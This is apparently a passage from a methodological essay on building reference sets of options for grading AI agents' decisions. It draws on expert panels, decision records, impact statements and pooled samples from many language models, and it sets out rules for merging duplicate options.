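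The students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones, 7.2 against 7.3 on a nine-point scale. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their lists. Extra time alone seems to help less. The Oklahoma students added only 2.3 actions each during the week with a log book, though they had already been through two rounds of questioning. A second session a few days later should therefore include the warning and a target.

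The experts meet for the first time in the discussion stage. They take turns reading out one option at a time, so that nobody's list dominates, and add any others that the discussion brings to mind. The compilers keep every feasible option, even if only one person proposed it, and merge duplicates afterwards.

Experts are poor judges of when a list is complete. In the problem of the penniless Canadian, the median graduate guessed that they had missed 4 reasonable actions, and the median undergraduate guessed 5. The tree for that problem has 28 branches, excluding long shots and useless ideas, and the average graduate had covered 8.

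It is better to stop consulting experts once new ones add little. The compilers might set a minimum panel size, then continue until three experts in a row add no serious option. This rule limits the cost of the panel but can't establish that the list is complete. If one expert in five would think of an option, there is a 51% chance that three in a row will all miss it, so the compilers still need a separate estimate of how many options are missing.

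### How other tests use expert answers

Employers and professional schools already use tests that rely on experts to judge what to do in difficult situations. Two kinds, situational judgment tests and script concordance tests, have recently been adapted for language models.

A situational judgment test describes a realistic problem at work and asks the candidate to choose the most appropriate response from a list. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for models that play police officers. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable and feasible responses, and a language model then produced variations. A psychologist and a patrol officer checked 30 of the resulting tests.

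Requiring every response to be reasonable is a good rule, because a model can't do well merely by rejecting silly answers. However, the six responses match the six traits of a personality model, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. That suits Yost and colleagues, who want to measure behavioral tendencies, but it doesn't show whether a seventh response would have been better than all six.

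A script concordance test, used in medical education, measures how people revise a judgment under uncertainty. Each question presents a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The candidate says on a scale from −2 to +2 how the information changes the case for that option. No single answer is correct. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and in the usual scoring rule an answer $r$ earns

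$$\text{credit}(r) = \frac{n_r}{\max_q n_q}$$

where $n_r$ is the number of panelists who gave that answer and the denominator is the number who gave the most popular one. If 8 of 13 experts choose +1, 4 choose +2 and 1 chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.125.

The panel in *Pain Management in Older Adults* consisted of 13 geriatricians who had not helped write or select the cases. Compilers of option sets should likewise have values assigned by people who didn't propose the options, since people may favor their own proposals. They shouldn't copy the scoring rule, because it rewards agreement with the majority and would give almost no credit to an excellent option that only one expert thought of.

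Researchers who want a single answer key resolve disagreements between experts. For *ER-Reason* (2025), a test of how language models reason about emergency patients, two senior physicians independently judged each step of the diagnosis and a third settled their disagreements. This requires fewer physicians than a panel of 13, but the finished key doesn't show where competent physicians differed.

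When experts disagree about an option's value, their separate estimates are worth keeping. Suppose half the panel values the second supplier at 90 points because they trust its delivery dates, and the other half values it at 50. The average is the 70 points used so far, which gives a relative grade of 0.77. But the second supplier is the best option under the first group's values and earns 1.00, while it earns only 0.46 under the second group's. A grader who sees only the average would mark the agent down with more confidence than the experts' estimates justify.

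Panel size also affects how precise the average values are. If individual experts' values have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is 8.7 points with 3 experts and 4.2 with 13. The second supplier and the sister plant are only 15 points apart, so three experts could easily rank them in the wrong order.

One reason to doubt that language models could replace the panel is how they score when they take such tests themselves. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions, which PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* credits to McCoy and colleagues (2025). AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that the models often scored below senior residents because of overconfidence. Those models are now at least a year old,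 and newer ones may do better.

In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, ChatGPT-4o wrote a 32-question script concordance test, and six language models replaced the expert panel that normally produces the scoring key. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, by İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, tests more directly whether models can imitate a panel, by comparing them with an international panel's views on what surgeons should report. The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, but they tended to approve of everything and couldn't reliably tell items the experts agreed on from those they disputed. Compilers who used such models as a panel would get a plausible ranking but miss much of the experts' disagreement.

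### What experts miss

Experts think of what they would do themselves, so they may miss options that only a software agent would attempt. With three hours to decide about the late delivery, a human buyer might call a few approved suppliers. An agent could write to all of them, compare the replies as they arrive, and combine small quantities from nine suppliers into one order of 400 units. It could also ask every customer which date they really need, then send only the urgent units by air. A purchasing manager may never have considered this because it would take a week of phone calls.

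The panel should include someone who runs AI agents and knows what they can do in a morning. Near the end of each session, the compilers could also ask panelists what they would do if they had a hundred tireless assistants until noon. This prompt is untested, but like prompting with objectives, it directs attention to a part of the problem that people tend to skip.

These options still have to pass the screening tests; nine small orders, for instance, could cost more than one large one. Experts can help screen options they would never have proposed. A purchasing manager can predict better than most agent developers how customers will react when an agent asks them all on the same morning whether they could manage with a late delivery.

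## Taking options from records of real decisions

Records come from people who faced a real decision, so they can contain options that a panel of experts, who have to imagine the decision, didn't think of. Some records list the alternatives that people considered and rejected, usually with reasons, and compilers can copy these. Most records contain only the action someone took, so compilers have to collect many similar cases to find options in what different people did.

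### Environmental impact statements

Organizations rarely record the options they rejected unless they have to. In the US, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to do so. Before an agency approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a mine or pipeline, it must prepare an environmental impact statement that discusses alternatives.

The standard for those alternatives has narrowed. The original law required only "alternatives". Since 2023 it has required a "reasonable range" of them that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments* (Legal Planet, 2024) points out that a neighboring provision added at the same time requires feasible alternatives without mentioning the proposal's purpose, so it was unclear how widely an agency had to look.

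In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, withdrew its government-wide regulations. Agencies and courts had applied such rules for nearly five decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that in the same year the council told agencies to consider the no-action alternative only if it is "feasible", and the Supreme Court held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what information is relevant in a statement.

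Congress has since changed the law again, through a permitting act that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). Under the act, the lead agency controls both the stated purpose and the alternatives, which must align with the project sponsor's goals (Foley & Lardner, *Congress Passes BAAJA*, 2026).

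An agency can word a purpose so that only one option fits it. In a 1991 case about a cargo hub at Toledo's airport, opponents argued that the Federal Aviation Administration should have analyzed leaving the carrier, Burlington, at its existing base in Fort Wayne. They lost on this point because the agency had defined its goal as helping to launch a new hub in Toledo. Wording the purchasing agent's purpose as "Get the supplier to deliver sooner" would likewise narrow its list to one option.

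Compilers should therefore compare the purpose in the statement with the goal in their own decision record, and note which version of the law applied. A short list of alternatives in a statement from 2027 might reflect the sponsor's goals rather than a shortage of options. Older statements can include alternatives the applicant couldn't carry out, because federal guidance used to ask for them if they were reasonable.

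Public comments are another source of options, since outsiders sometimes propose ones the agency left out. The new law keeps the comment period when an agency announces that it will prepare a statement, but doesn't require agencies to take comments on the draft, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

Researchers have begun testing models on these documents. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) uses nine statements, and its questions include which alternatives an agency discussed and why it didn't consider a particular one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Dense Retrievers in Interdisciplinary Domains* (2025) tests search models with questions from ten statements. These benchmarks are relevant to people compiling option sets who want a model to extract alternatives from long documents, but they don't test whether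 the agency considered the right ones.

### Analyses of alternatives

AI agents seldom make decisions like where to put a pipeline, so few of the options in impact statements will be useful for grading them. The same is true of the options in an "analysis of alternatives", in which federal agencies considering a large purchase compare the effectiveness, cost and risks of several ways to meet a need. But the format is a good model for the records a company might keep of its own decisions.

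The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has published best practices for these analyses. *DOE and NNSA Project Management* (2014) listed 24, drawn from the policies of public and private organizations, and GAO now has 22. One of them, in *Document and review the AOA process*, is to put everything in a single document, including a description of each alternative, the constraints and assumptions behind it, and the reasons for rating it viable or nonviable.

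Such a document is so useful here because it gives reasons. If an option was ruled out because no staff were available at night, compilers can check, rather than guess, whether that reason applies to a software agent.

Agencies don't always follow the practices, so a document with the right title may still have an incomplete list of options. In *Joint Intelligence Analysis Complex* (2016), GAO found that the Defense Department only partially followed the practices when it decided to consolidate an intelligence center and move it to a Royal Air Force base.

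### Software decision records

Software teams' decision records are closer to the work of AI agents, because coding agents also choose databases and testing tools. An architecture decision record is a short note explaining one such choice. Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011, according to *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on Martin Fowler's website.

In *Context Matters*, Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026) assembled more than 4,500 of these records from 750 open-source projects. But the basic format has fields only for the context, the decision and its consequences, with none for rejected options. The paper's sample record documents a decision to adopt a testing framework called Jest and names no alternatives. Some newer templates, including Markdown ADR, do have a field for the options considered.

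The records are also short. In the collection used for *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025), the median context was about 45 words, which is too little to establish the budget, the deadline or what the team knew. Compilers often have to look elsewhere for this information. AWS's *Master architecture decision records (ADRs)* advises teams to explore alternatives in a separate design document and link to it. In an informal review of a sample of records, Gupta and colleagues found that some replaced the reasoning with links to wikis or issue trackers, and others relied on unwritten knowledge. Meetings may fill some of these gaps. *GADR* (2026) is about gathering decision records from meeting transcriptions, which could contain options that someone suggested but the team never wrote down.

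Python enhancement proposals, in which programmers argue for changes to the Python language, are better in this respect. Their template has a section for rejected ideas, where authors are supposed to explain each rejection, partly so that nobody has to repeat the argument. For example, the 2018 proposal for the := operator, which stores a value in the middle of a larger expression, describes the option of using the word "as" instead. The authors rejected it because "as" already has a different meaning elsewhere in Python. People compiling an option set can judge whether that is a good reason.

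Tests of models on architecture records mostly measure imitation. Gupta and colleagues gave four models the title of a record and asked them to write the rest. Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the project's three previous records raised its word-overlap score from 0.26 to 0.36. They acknowledge that a higher score means only that the text is closer to the human record, which may itself be flawed. A model would therefore lose points for proposing something better than Jest.

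Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, show how much a human record can leave out. They took 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub and asked five models, all now old, to give reasons for the decisions people had made. About 27% of the models' arguments matched ones the human experts had given. Most of the others were also helpful, and only 2% to 3% were potentially misleading. The study counted arguments rather than options, but people who left out so many good reasons probably didn't list every good alternative either. Compilers should therefore treat a rejected-options field as an incomplete source of options.

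### Recovering options from logs and case files

A service ticket or a patient's chart usually records what someone did but not the alternatives, which are in other people's tickets and charts. If one buyer responded to a late delivery by paying for air freight and another ordered from a different supplier, each action is a candidate option for the other buyer's decision.

To use a log this way, the compilers search for similar cases, write down the action taken in each, and screen every action against the decision record. They should record the first action taken after the problem arose, because a buyer who ended up ordering air freight may have waited four days first, and by then knew more than the agent did on Monday morning.

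It is hard to decide which cases count as similar. Suppose a search of the company's log for "supplier late" finds six tickets.

| Past case | What the buyer did | Open to the agent now? |
|---|---|---|
| Same part, due in ten days | Paid for air freight | Yes |
| Same part, due in twelve days | Ordered from the second approved supplier | Yes |
| Different part, due in ten days | Borrowed stock from the sister plant | Yes |
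| Same part, due in eight weeks | Had a new supplier approved, then ordered from it | No, approval takes three weeks |
| Same part, $40,000 to spend | Chartered a plane | No, over budget |
| Same part, handled by a senior manager | Bought from the broker | No, the agent lacks authority |

Half of these actions were never available to the agent. If screening missed one, an agent that made its best available choice could get a lower grade, as happened when the broker was wrongly kept on the list.

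Stricter matching would prevent this, but it would also exclude good options. If the compilers accept only tickets with the same part and a similar deadline, budget and level of authority, they are left with the first two and lose the sister plant, which is the best option of all. It is better to search loosely and then screen the results strictly. Compilers who can't screen every case by hand should match only on details that determine which options are open, such as the deadline and the spending limit.

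None of the six tickets shows a buyer waiting, because people who do nothing often don't open a ticket. Logs tend to leave out inaction, so the compilers have to add it as an option.

The same problems arise in medicine, where the stakes are higher. Matching patients on diagnosis alone could put penicillin on the list for someone who is allergic to it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) matched much more closely, using vital signs, laboratory results and other data to sort the conditions of about 17,000 intensive-care cases into 750 groups. They described each treatment as one of 25 dose combinations, pairing one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. A list built from these combinations could never include changing the antibiotic,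 however often doctors did so. The way compilers code the actions in a log therefore limits which options they can find.

### Weak alternatives and missing ones

People often write records to justify a choice, and a bad alternative makes the favorite look good. *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (2023) calls such an alternative a "Dummy Alternative". Its example is a team that chooses PostgreSQL and lists building its own database system as the only other option. The obvious sign is that well-known competitors are missing. Another is that the author dismisses an alternative in one sentence and no one seems to have argued for it.

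The law can encourage something similar. Since 2023, agencies that include a no-action alternative in an impact statement have had to analyze the negative environmental effects of not going ahead with the proposal. The law firm Perkins Coie says this effectively emphasizes the proposal's benefits.

To correct for weak alternatives, compilers can ask someone with no stake in the decision to write the strongest version of each rejected option and look for competitive options the record left out. They should also score the options anew instead of reusing scores from the record. Screening will remove a dummy option that can't work, but one that is feasible but terrible can stay on the list and inflate everyone's grade. For example, adding "cancel every customer order" to the late-delivery list at −15 points would raise the second supplier's relative grade from 0.77 to 0.85.

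Good options can also be lost before anyone writes anything down. Ellig and Broughel write in *Regulatory Alternatives* that US agencies often decide what regulation to issue before they consider alternatives. Compilers should be suspicious of a record with only one option, or of a recommendation that predates the analysis supporting it. Early drafts and emails may contain options that the final version lacks. If they don't, compilers can ask the people who were involved.

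The critical decision method is a way to do that. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s, drawing on their interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks for an account of one real incident, builds a timeline from it, and marks the moments when the person could have acted differently. The interviewer then returns to each moment and asks what the person could see, what they wanted, and what other courses of action they considered or had available. The interviewer also varies details of the situation to find out what would have led to a different choice, for example by asking a buyer what they would have done if the freight company had been closed.

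The word "available" is important in those questions because asking experienced buyers only what they considered could produce very short lists. In an early study of fire commanders, Klein and colleagues found signs that the commanders had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of 156 decision points. Mostly, the commanders recognized the situation and acted. It is also worth asking buyers what a colleague might have done, or what they would have tried if their first idea had failed.

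### Hindsight, habit and human limits

Interviews and late write-ups both suffer from hindsight. A record is suspect if someone wrote it after the result was known, or if its reasons depend on something nobody knew at the time. *An Adoption Model for Architectural Decision Making and Capturing* (2023) distinguishes records that teams create once, after the fact, from those that guide the work as it happens. The second kind is safer. Software teams often keep old versions of their files, so the people compiling the option set can read the earliest one. In an interview, they can ask which options came to mind at the time and which came later. Later options can still go on the list if they pass the usual screening tests.

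Habit is harder to spot from inside one organization. If buyers used air freight for 36 of the last 40 late deliveries, air freight may have been the best option each time, or the company may have a standing contract with a freight firm. Compilers can look at what other plants and companies did in similar cases, and ask the buyers when they last tried something else. They shouldn't judge how good an action is by how often it was taken.

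Finally, people reject options for reasons that don't apply to software, such as the two days it would take to phone every approved supplier. Compilers can recognize these reasons by mentions of staff time, office hours or tedium. They should put such an option back on the list and screen it again, but they can do this only when the record includes the reason. If a purchasing log has no entry for contacting every supplier, the compilers can't tell whether it was a bad idea or just too much work.

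## Pooling options sampled from many models

Language models are the fastest source of options. For the late delivery, the compilers could collect hundreds of proposals in an afternoon. But those proposals might contain only a dozen distinct options, and if one model misses an option, the others may miss it too.

### Pooling in information retrieval

Researchers who test search engines have a similar problem. They need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to each test query, but a large collection has too many documents for people to read. They solve this by pooling, which means combining the top results of many different search systems, often the first 100 from each. People judge every document in the pool, and the researchers treat all the others as irrelevant.

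For a reference option set, the experts, records and models take the place of the search systems. The pool is the union of the options they contribute, and the compilers screen and value each one. Unlike a search collection, which is a fixed set of documents, nobody has a complete collection of options, so assuming that anything outside the pool is worthless is riskier than in search. Graders need to treat choices outside the pool separately.

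Pooling can compare search systems fairly without finding every relevant document, as long as the ones it finds are an unbiased sample. Missing a random tenth of the relevant documents affects all systems about equally, but missing one kind of document gives an unfairly low score to a system that is good at finding that kind.

Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, found a bias of this sort in a pool made from the top 55 results of each of 50 search runs on about a million news articles. On average, a word from the short titles of the 50 topics appeared in 72% of the articles that people judged relevant, compared with 59% for the same topics in an older collection half the size. Search systems rank articles containing the title words first, and a larger collection has enough of those to fill the pool and keep out other relevant articles.

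One run exposed the problem. Its queries came from articles that people had judged relevant in the older collection, so it depended much less on the titles. Of the 2,750 documents it contributed to the pool, 405 were relevant and had been supplied by no other run, even though its overall accuracy was only slightly above the median. The other 49 runs missed these documents, although they were more varied than usual and some involved human searchers. Buckley and colleagues believe that two collections of 25 million web pages have the same bias, but most runs on those collections started from the title alone, and none was different enough to reveal it.

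A decision record can bias a pool of options in the same way. The record for the late delivery mentions approved suppliers, freight booking and the stock at both plants, so most models will probably propose the second supplier, air freight and the sister plant. It contains nothing about offering some customers a similar part already in stock, so that option might come up once in a hundred runs, or never. Repeating the same prompt would mostly produce more copies of the first three options.

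The compilers can reduce this bias by giving some runs only the goal, the quantity and the deadline, without the list of tools and suppliers. More of the resulting proposals will fail the screening tests, but the rest will depend less on the wording of the record. The compilers can also adapt Buckley and colleagues' check by counting what share of the options from each source use something the record names. If 95% of the models' options do but only 60% of the experts' do, the prompt is probably influencing what the models propose.

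### How alike models' answers are

The best-known study of this question is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely pairs of lists matched. A score near 1 means two answers are almost the same, while answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

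Answers from a single model were very similar to each other. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Using different models helped less than one might expect, because the average similarity between two models' answers still ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

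These scores exaggerate how often the models had the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the original answers and found that two different ideas answering the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

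For the reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, in 18.4%. There were 37 different comparisons in all, many of them rare. If options follow the same pattern, a few obvious ones will dominate the pool, and compilers of a reference set will have to sample heavily to find the rest.

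### Why ten models may count as little more than one

Adding models helps less when they make the same mistakes. For $N$ models with an average correlation $\rho$ between their answers, *The Universe of Universes* (2026) gives the number of independent models they are worth as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, ten models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. However many models the compilers add, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$, or 1.25 in this case. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly finds that adding equally correlated models can't reduce the error of their combined answer below a fixed limit. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the errors of more capable models are more strongly correlated.

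The formula applies to votes and averages, but a pool needs only one model to propose an option. Suppose each model has a probability $p$ of proposing it. With probability $\rho$ all $N$ models act as one, and otherwise they act independently. The correlation between any two models is then $\rho$, and the chance that at least one proposes the option is

$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

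The last column of the table uses this formula with $p = 0.2$ and $N = 10$.

| Correlation | Ten models are worth | A hundred models are worth | Chance that ten models find the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.8, ten models have a 34% chance of finding the option, compared with 20% for one model and 36% for two independent ones. The Hivemind study's similarity scores do not justify using 0.8, because they measure how alike two texts are, not whether two models miss the same options. The compilers could estimate the correlation from a trial run by recording which models proposed which options.

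### Variety from people and from models

Most experiments comparing people's ideas with models' ideas are about new products. In 2024, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch tested ways of prompting a model for more varied ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports that two methods worked best. One was to give the model a role, such as Steve Jobs. The other was to have it draft short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then write them out in full. Later studies have tested whether such methods can match the variety of human ideas.

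*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, before language models were in wide use, with a pool of ideas drawn equally from four companies' models. The variety of each set was scored as one minus the average similarity among its ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773 and the pooled ideas scored 0.763, which was not significantly different.

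The best of the four models scored 0.756 by itself, so this result is weaker support for pooling than it sounds. The pool mainly protected against a bad choice of model. The weakest of the four scored 0.682, and o3-mini, which was not in the pool, scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organizers. All these models are now well over a year old.

The unusual options that models miss may be worse on average than the ones they find. When Terwiesch and colleagues had potential customers rate 200 product ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4, 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to say they would buy the product. The missed options still matter for a reference option set, because a single excellent option can change the regret and relative grade of every choice.

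Deng and colleagues suspected that similarity scores had exaggerated the gap between people and models, because people word the same idea in different ways, while models describe different ideas in the same style. In their example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, but two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37. They instead sorted each idea by the type of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which gave 810 possible combinations.

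In Deng and colleagues' first experiment, 99 people each proposed ten fitness products, and so did GPT-4o in 99 separate sessions. The people covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o covered 89. Giving each session the role of a famous fitness entrepreneur raised GPT-4o's total to 164. Randomly chosen ordinary roles, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as the people. When the researchers combined ordinary roles with the draft-and-revise method, GPT-4o covered 240 combinations in 83 sessions, compared with 196 for 83 people.

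Models can produce more variety than people, but only with deliberate prompting, and newer models may need it more. Without a role, ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol produced first ideas that covered an average of 4.2 of the 28 categories, where the lowest possible number is 3. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3. Roles may also work better for some tasks than others. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that, with three different models, metaphors from simulated people were less varied than those from every human group tested.

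In *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025) studied decisions instead of products. They took 106 requests for advice on Reddit and extracted the actions commenters suggested, an average of 14 per request. Three small models then proposed actions for the same requests. The models matched only 1.6% to 4.3% of the human suggestions, depending on the model and the number of examples in the prompt. For every human suggestion, they also proposed 1.1 to 1.6 actions that no commenter had suggested, and most of those in a hand-checked sample were useful.

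The overlap is low partly because the matching rule is strict. For example, telling the truth and telling the truth "if you value the friendship" would count as different actions. The models were also small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and current ones would probably match more. But of these studies, this one comes closest to building a reference option set, and it suggests that people and models each find many options the other misses.

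### How to sample the models

A good sampling plan depends on several choices, and each has a cost.

Using models from several companies is better than using several versions from one company, because the versions are more likely to share training data and therefore miss the same options. The compilers should also include at least one model that isn't among the strongest, since Buckley and colleagues' most useful run had only average accuracy. This does mean screening more poor proposals. If the agent's own model contributes, the compilers should record that, because it gives the agent an advantage.

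An option that comes up in 5% of runs has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 90 runs, but one that comes up in 1% of runs has only a 60% chance. More runs cost little, and Terwiesch and colleagues found that models kept covering more of the possible ideas as the number they generated rose from 100 to 1,000. But merging and screening the proposals takes far more work than generating them. Extra runs also can't produce an option that a model never proposes, so the plan needs other models and prompts.

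**One option per run or a list.** Asking for one option at a time to get independent answers mostly produces the most obvious option again and again. Terwiesch and colleagues found that asking for one idea per session sharply reduced variety. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 37 comparisons, and 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors, most of which came from five models.

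Lists have a drawback too, because the first few options influence the rest. Ten options per run is a reasonable compromise. The draft-and-revise method helps reduce this influence, since short titles give the model less text to imitate. The compilers should keep the order of each list and count the run as one sample, because its ten options aren't independent.

**Temperature** controls how often a model picks less likely words. In Terwiesch and colleagues' test, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the variety of GPT-4o's ideas from 0.618 to 0.679, which is less than the difference between some models. Above 1, the output often became unstable. A temperature of 1 is therefore sensible, and there is little to gain from tuning it further.

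**Prompts by objective or role.** The compilers can reuse the objectives they gave the experts and prompt one run for the cheapest ways to fill the orders, another for the fastest, and another for ways to keep the most important customers happy. They might also assign roles, such as a warehouse supervisor, a freight broker, a customer's production planner and an accountant. Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of roles by how different the first ideas they produce are, not by how detailed or realistic the roles sound.

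Assigning roles makes the runs differ more from one another, but it reduces the variety within each run. A GPT-4o session with no role added an average of 1.02 new categories per idea, while one with an ordinary role added 0.88. The draft-and-revise method raised the average with a role to 1.07. A role can also imply powers that the agent doesn't have, such as a senior manager's authority to buy from the broker, so every prompt should repeat the agent's limits.

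Once the first runs are finished, the compilers can show a model the options found so far and ask for others. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes models taking turns to add ideas, each given all the earlier ones. The group did better than any single model on a test of scientific creativity. However, options found this way depend on the earlier ones, so the compilers can't use them in estimates that assume independent samples. They should save this step for last and label the options it produces.

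Telling a model to avoid common answers helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this and other rewordings of the prompt. The strongest rewording reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a way to get varied answers from separate runs without showing them earlier answers. The model first maps the possible kinds of answer, and the runs then explore different parts of the map. For the late delivery, the map might include finding parts elsewhere, speeding up the shipment, needing fewer parts and changing the customers' dates. The weakness is that no run explores a kind of option missing from the map.

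For the late delivery, a plan might use three models from different companies, with 30 runs per model and ten options per run. Each model would do ten runs with no role, ten with different roles and ten with different objectives. Half the prompts in each group would include the full decision record, and the other half would include only the goal and the constraints. This would produce 900 proposals before the final round of requests for something different.

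### Combining models, experts and records

Models propose so many options that they could easily crowd out the other sources. Suppose the experts propose 60 options, the records supply 25 and the models 900, but the compilers have time to screen only 120. A random sample of 120 would contain about 110 from the models, 7 from the experts and 3 from the records.

A better rule is for the compilers to screen one option from the experts, one from the records and one from the models, then repeat. When one source runs out, they continue with the others. In this example they would screen all 25 options from the records and 47 or 48 from each of the other two sources. They should also rotate within each source, between individual experts, archives or models, and between the prompts given to each model. This rule is untested, but it prevents the kind of crowding that Buckley and colleagues found.

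As with the expert panel, one proposal is enough to keep a feasible option. Agreement among correlated models is weak evidence of how good an option is, so the number of times it came up shouldn't affect the value compilers give it. They should still record every source that proposed it, because later checks of the list depend on this record.

Experts and models should work separately at first, since even a few examples can narrow an expert's list. Then they can build on each other's work. In one of Terwiesch and colleagues' most successful methods, a model proposed different solutions to a need that a student had identified. Similarly, if the planner at the sister plant warns that its spare stock is reserved for next month, a model might suggest borrowing the parts now and replacing them when the late delivery arrives. The experts can also read the models' options and add any others that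 come to mind.

If there is money for only one more source, another expert or another company's records will probably add more than a fourth model would, unless that model proposed options that none of the others did in a trial run.

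## Deciding when two descriptions are the same option

"Air freight the parts" and "pay for faster shipping" are the same option if the grader only wants to know whether the agent considered spending money to save time. A grader scoring the agent's choice needs to separate them, because faster shipping could also mean an express truck, with a different price and a different chance of arriving in time. The compilers therefore need an equivalence rule, a rule for when two descriptions count as one option, and the right rule depends on what they want to grade.

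The 60 proposals from experts, 25 from records and 900 from models make 484,620 pairs to compare. Software can do most of the comparing, but people first have to write the rule for when two descriptions count as the same option.

### Five possible rules

The table shows how many options each pair of descriptions would count as under five rules. For the last pair, we assume that the second supplier adds the same cost as air freight and delivers on the same day.

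| Pair of descriptions | Same wording | Same first action | Same resources | Same expected consequences | Interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Air freight the parts" / "Fly the parts in" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Warn customers and wait" / "Warn customers, then air freight on Wednesday if nothing has shipped" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Borrow 400 units from the sister plant" / "Borrow 250 units and air freight 150" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
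| "Borrow stock from the sister plant" / "Ask for the stock, and order from the second supplier if the plant refuses" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Air freight the parts" / "Order from the second supplier" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Merging only options with identical wording is safe, but it leaves every paraphrase on the list as a separate option. Matching on the first action is easy to do from an agent's log, but it can merge a postponed plan with doing nothing, or a compound or conditional plan with a simple one. Matching on resources would treat any two ways of spending $9,000 as one option.

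Expected consequences are a poor test of whether two descriptions are the same option, even though an option's value depends on them. The compilers would have to forecast the results of every proposal before they knew how many options they had. Experts who disagreed about the second supplier's reliability would also disagree about whether ordering from it duplicates another option. And if air freight and the second supplier had the same expected consequences, they would become one entry, so the grader couldn't tell whether the agent had thought of both.

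The best test is whether the two descriptions are interchangeable. The compilers can ask whether a purchasing manager who had approved one would let the agent carry out the other without asking for approval again. The manager wouldn't care whether the agent said "fly" or "air freight", but would want to know if it was about to order from a different company.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to count how many different answers a model gives to the same request. It treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. By this measure, GPT-4o averaged fewer than three different answers in ten tries.

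"Benefit" is too broad a criterion for options, because a second description of air freight might add a useful price without describing a new option. A prompt from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) would have the same problem, since it has a model judge whether a second response gives the reader substantially new information. Different reasons for the same plan shouldn't make it a new option either. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two multiple-choice answers as equivalent if they select the same option, whatever the reasoning, and compilers can do the same.

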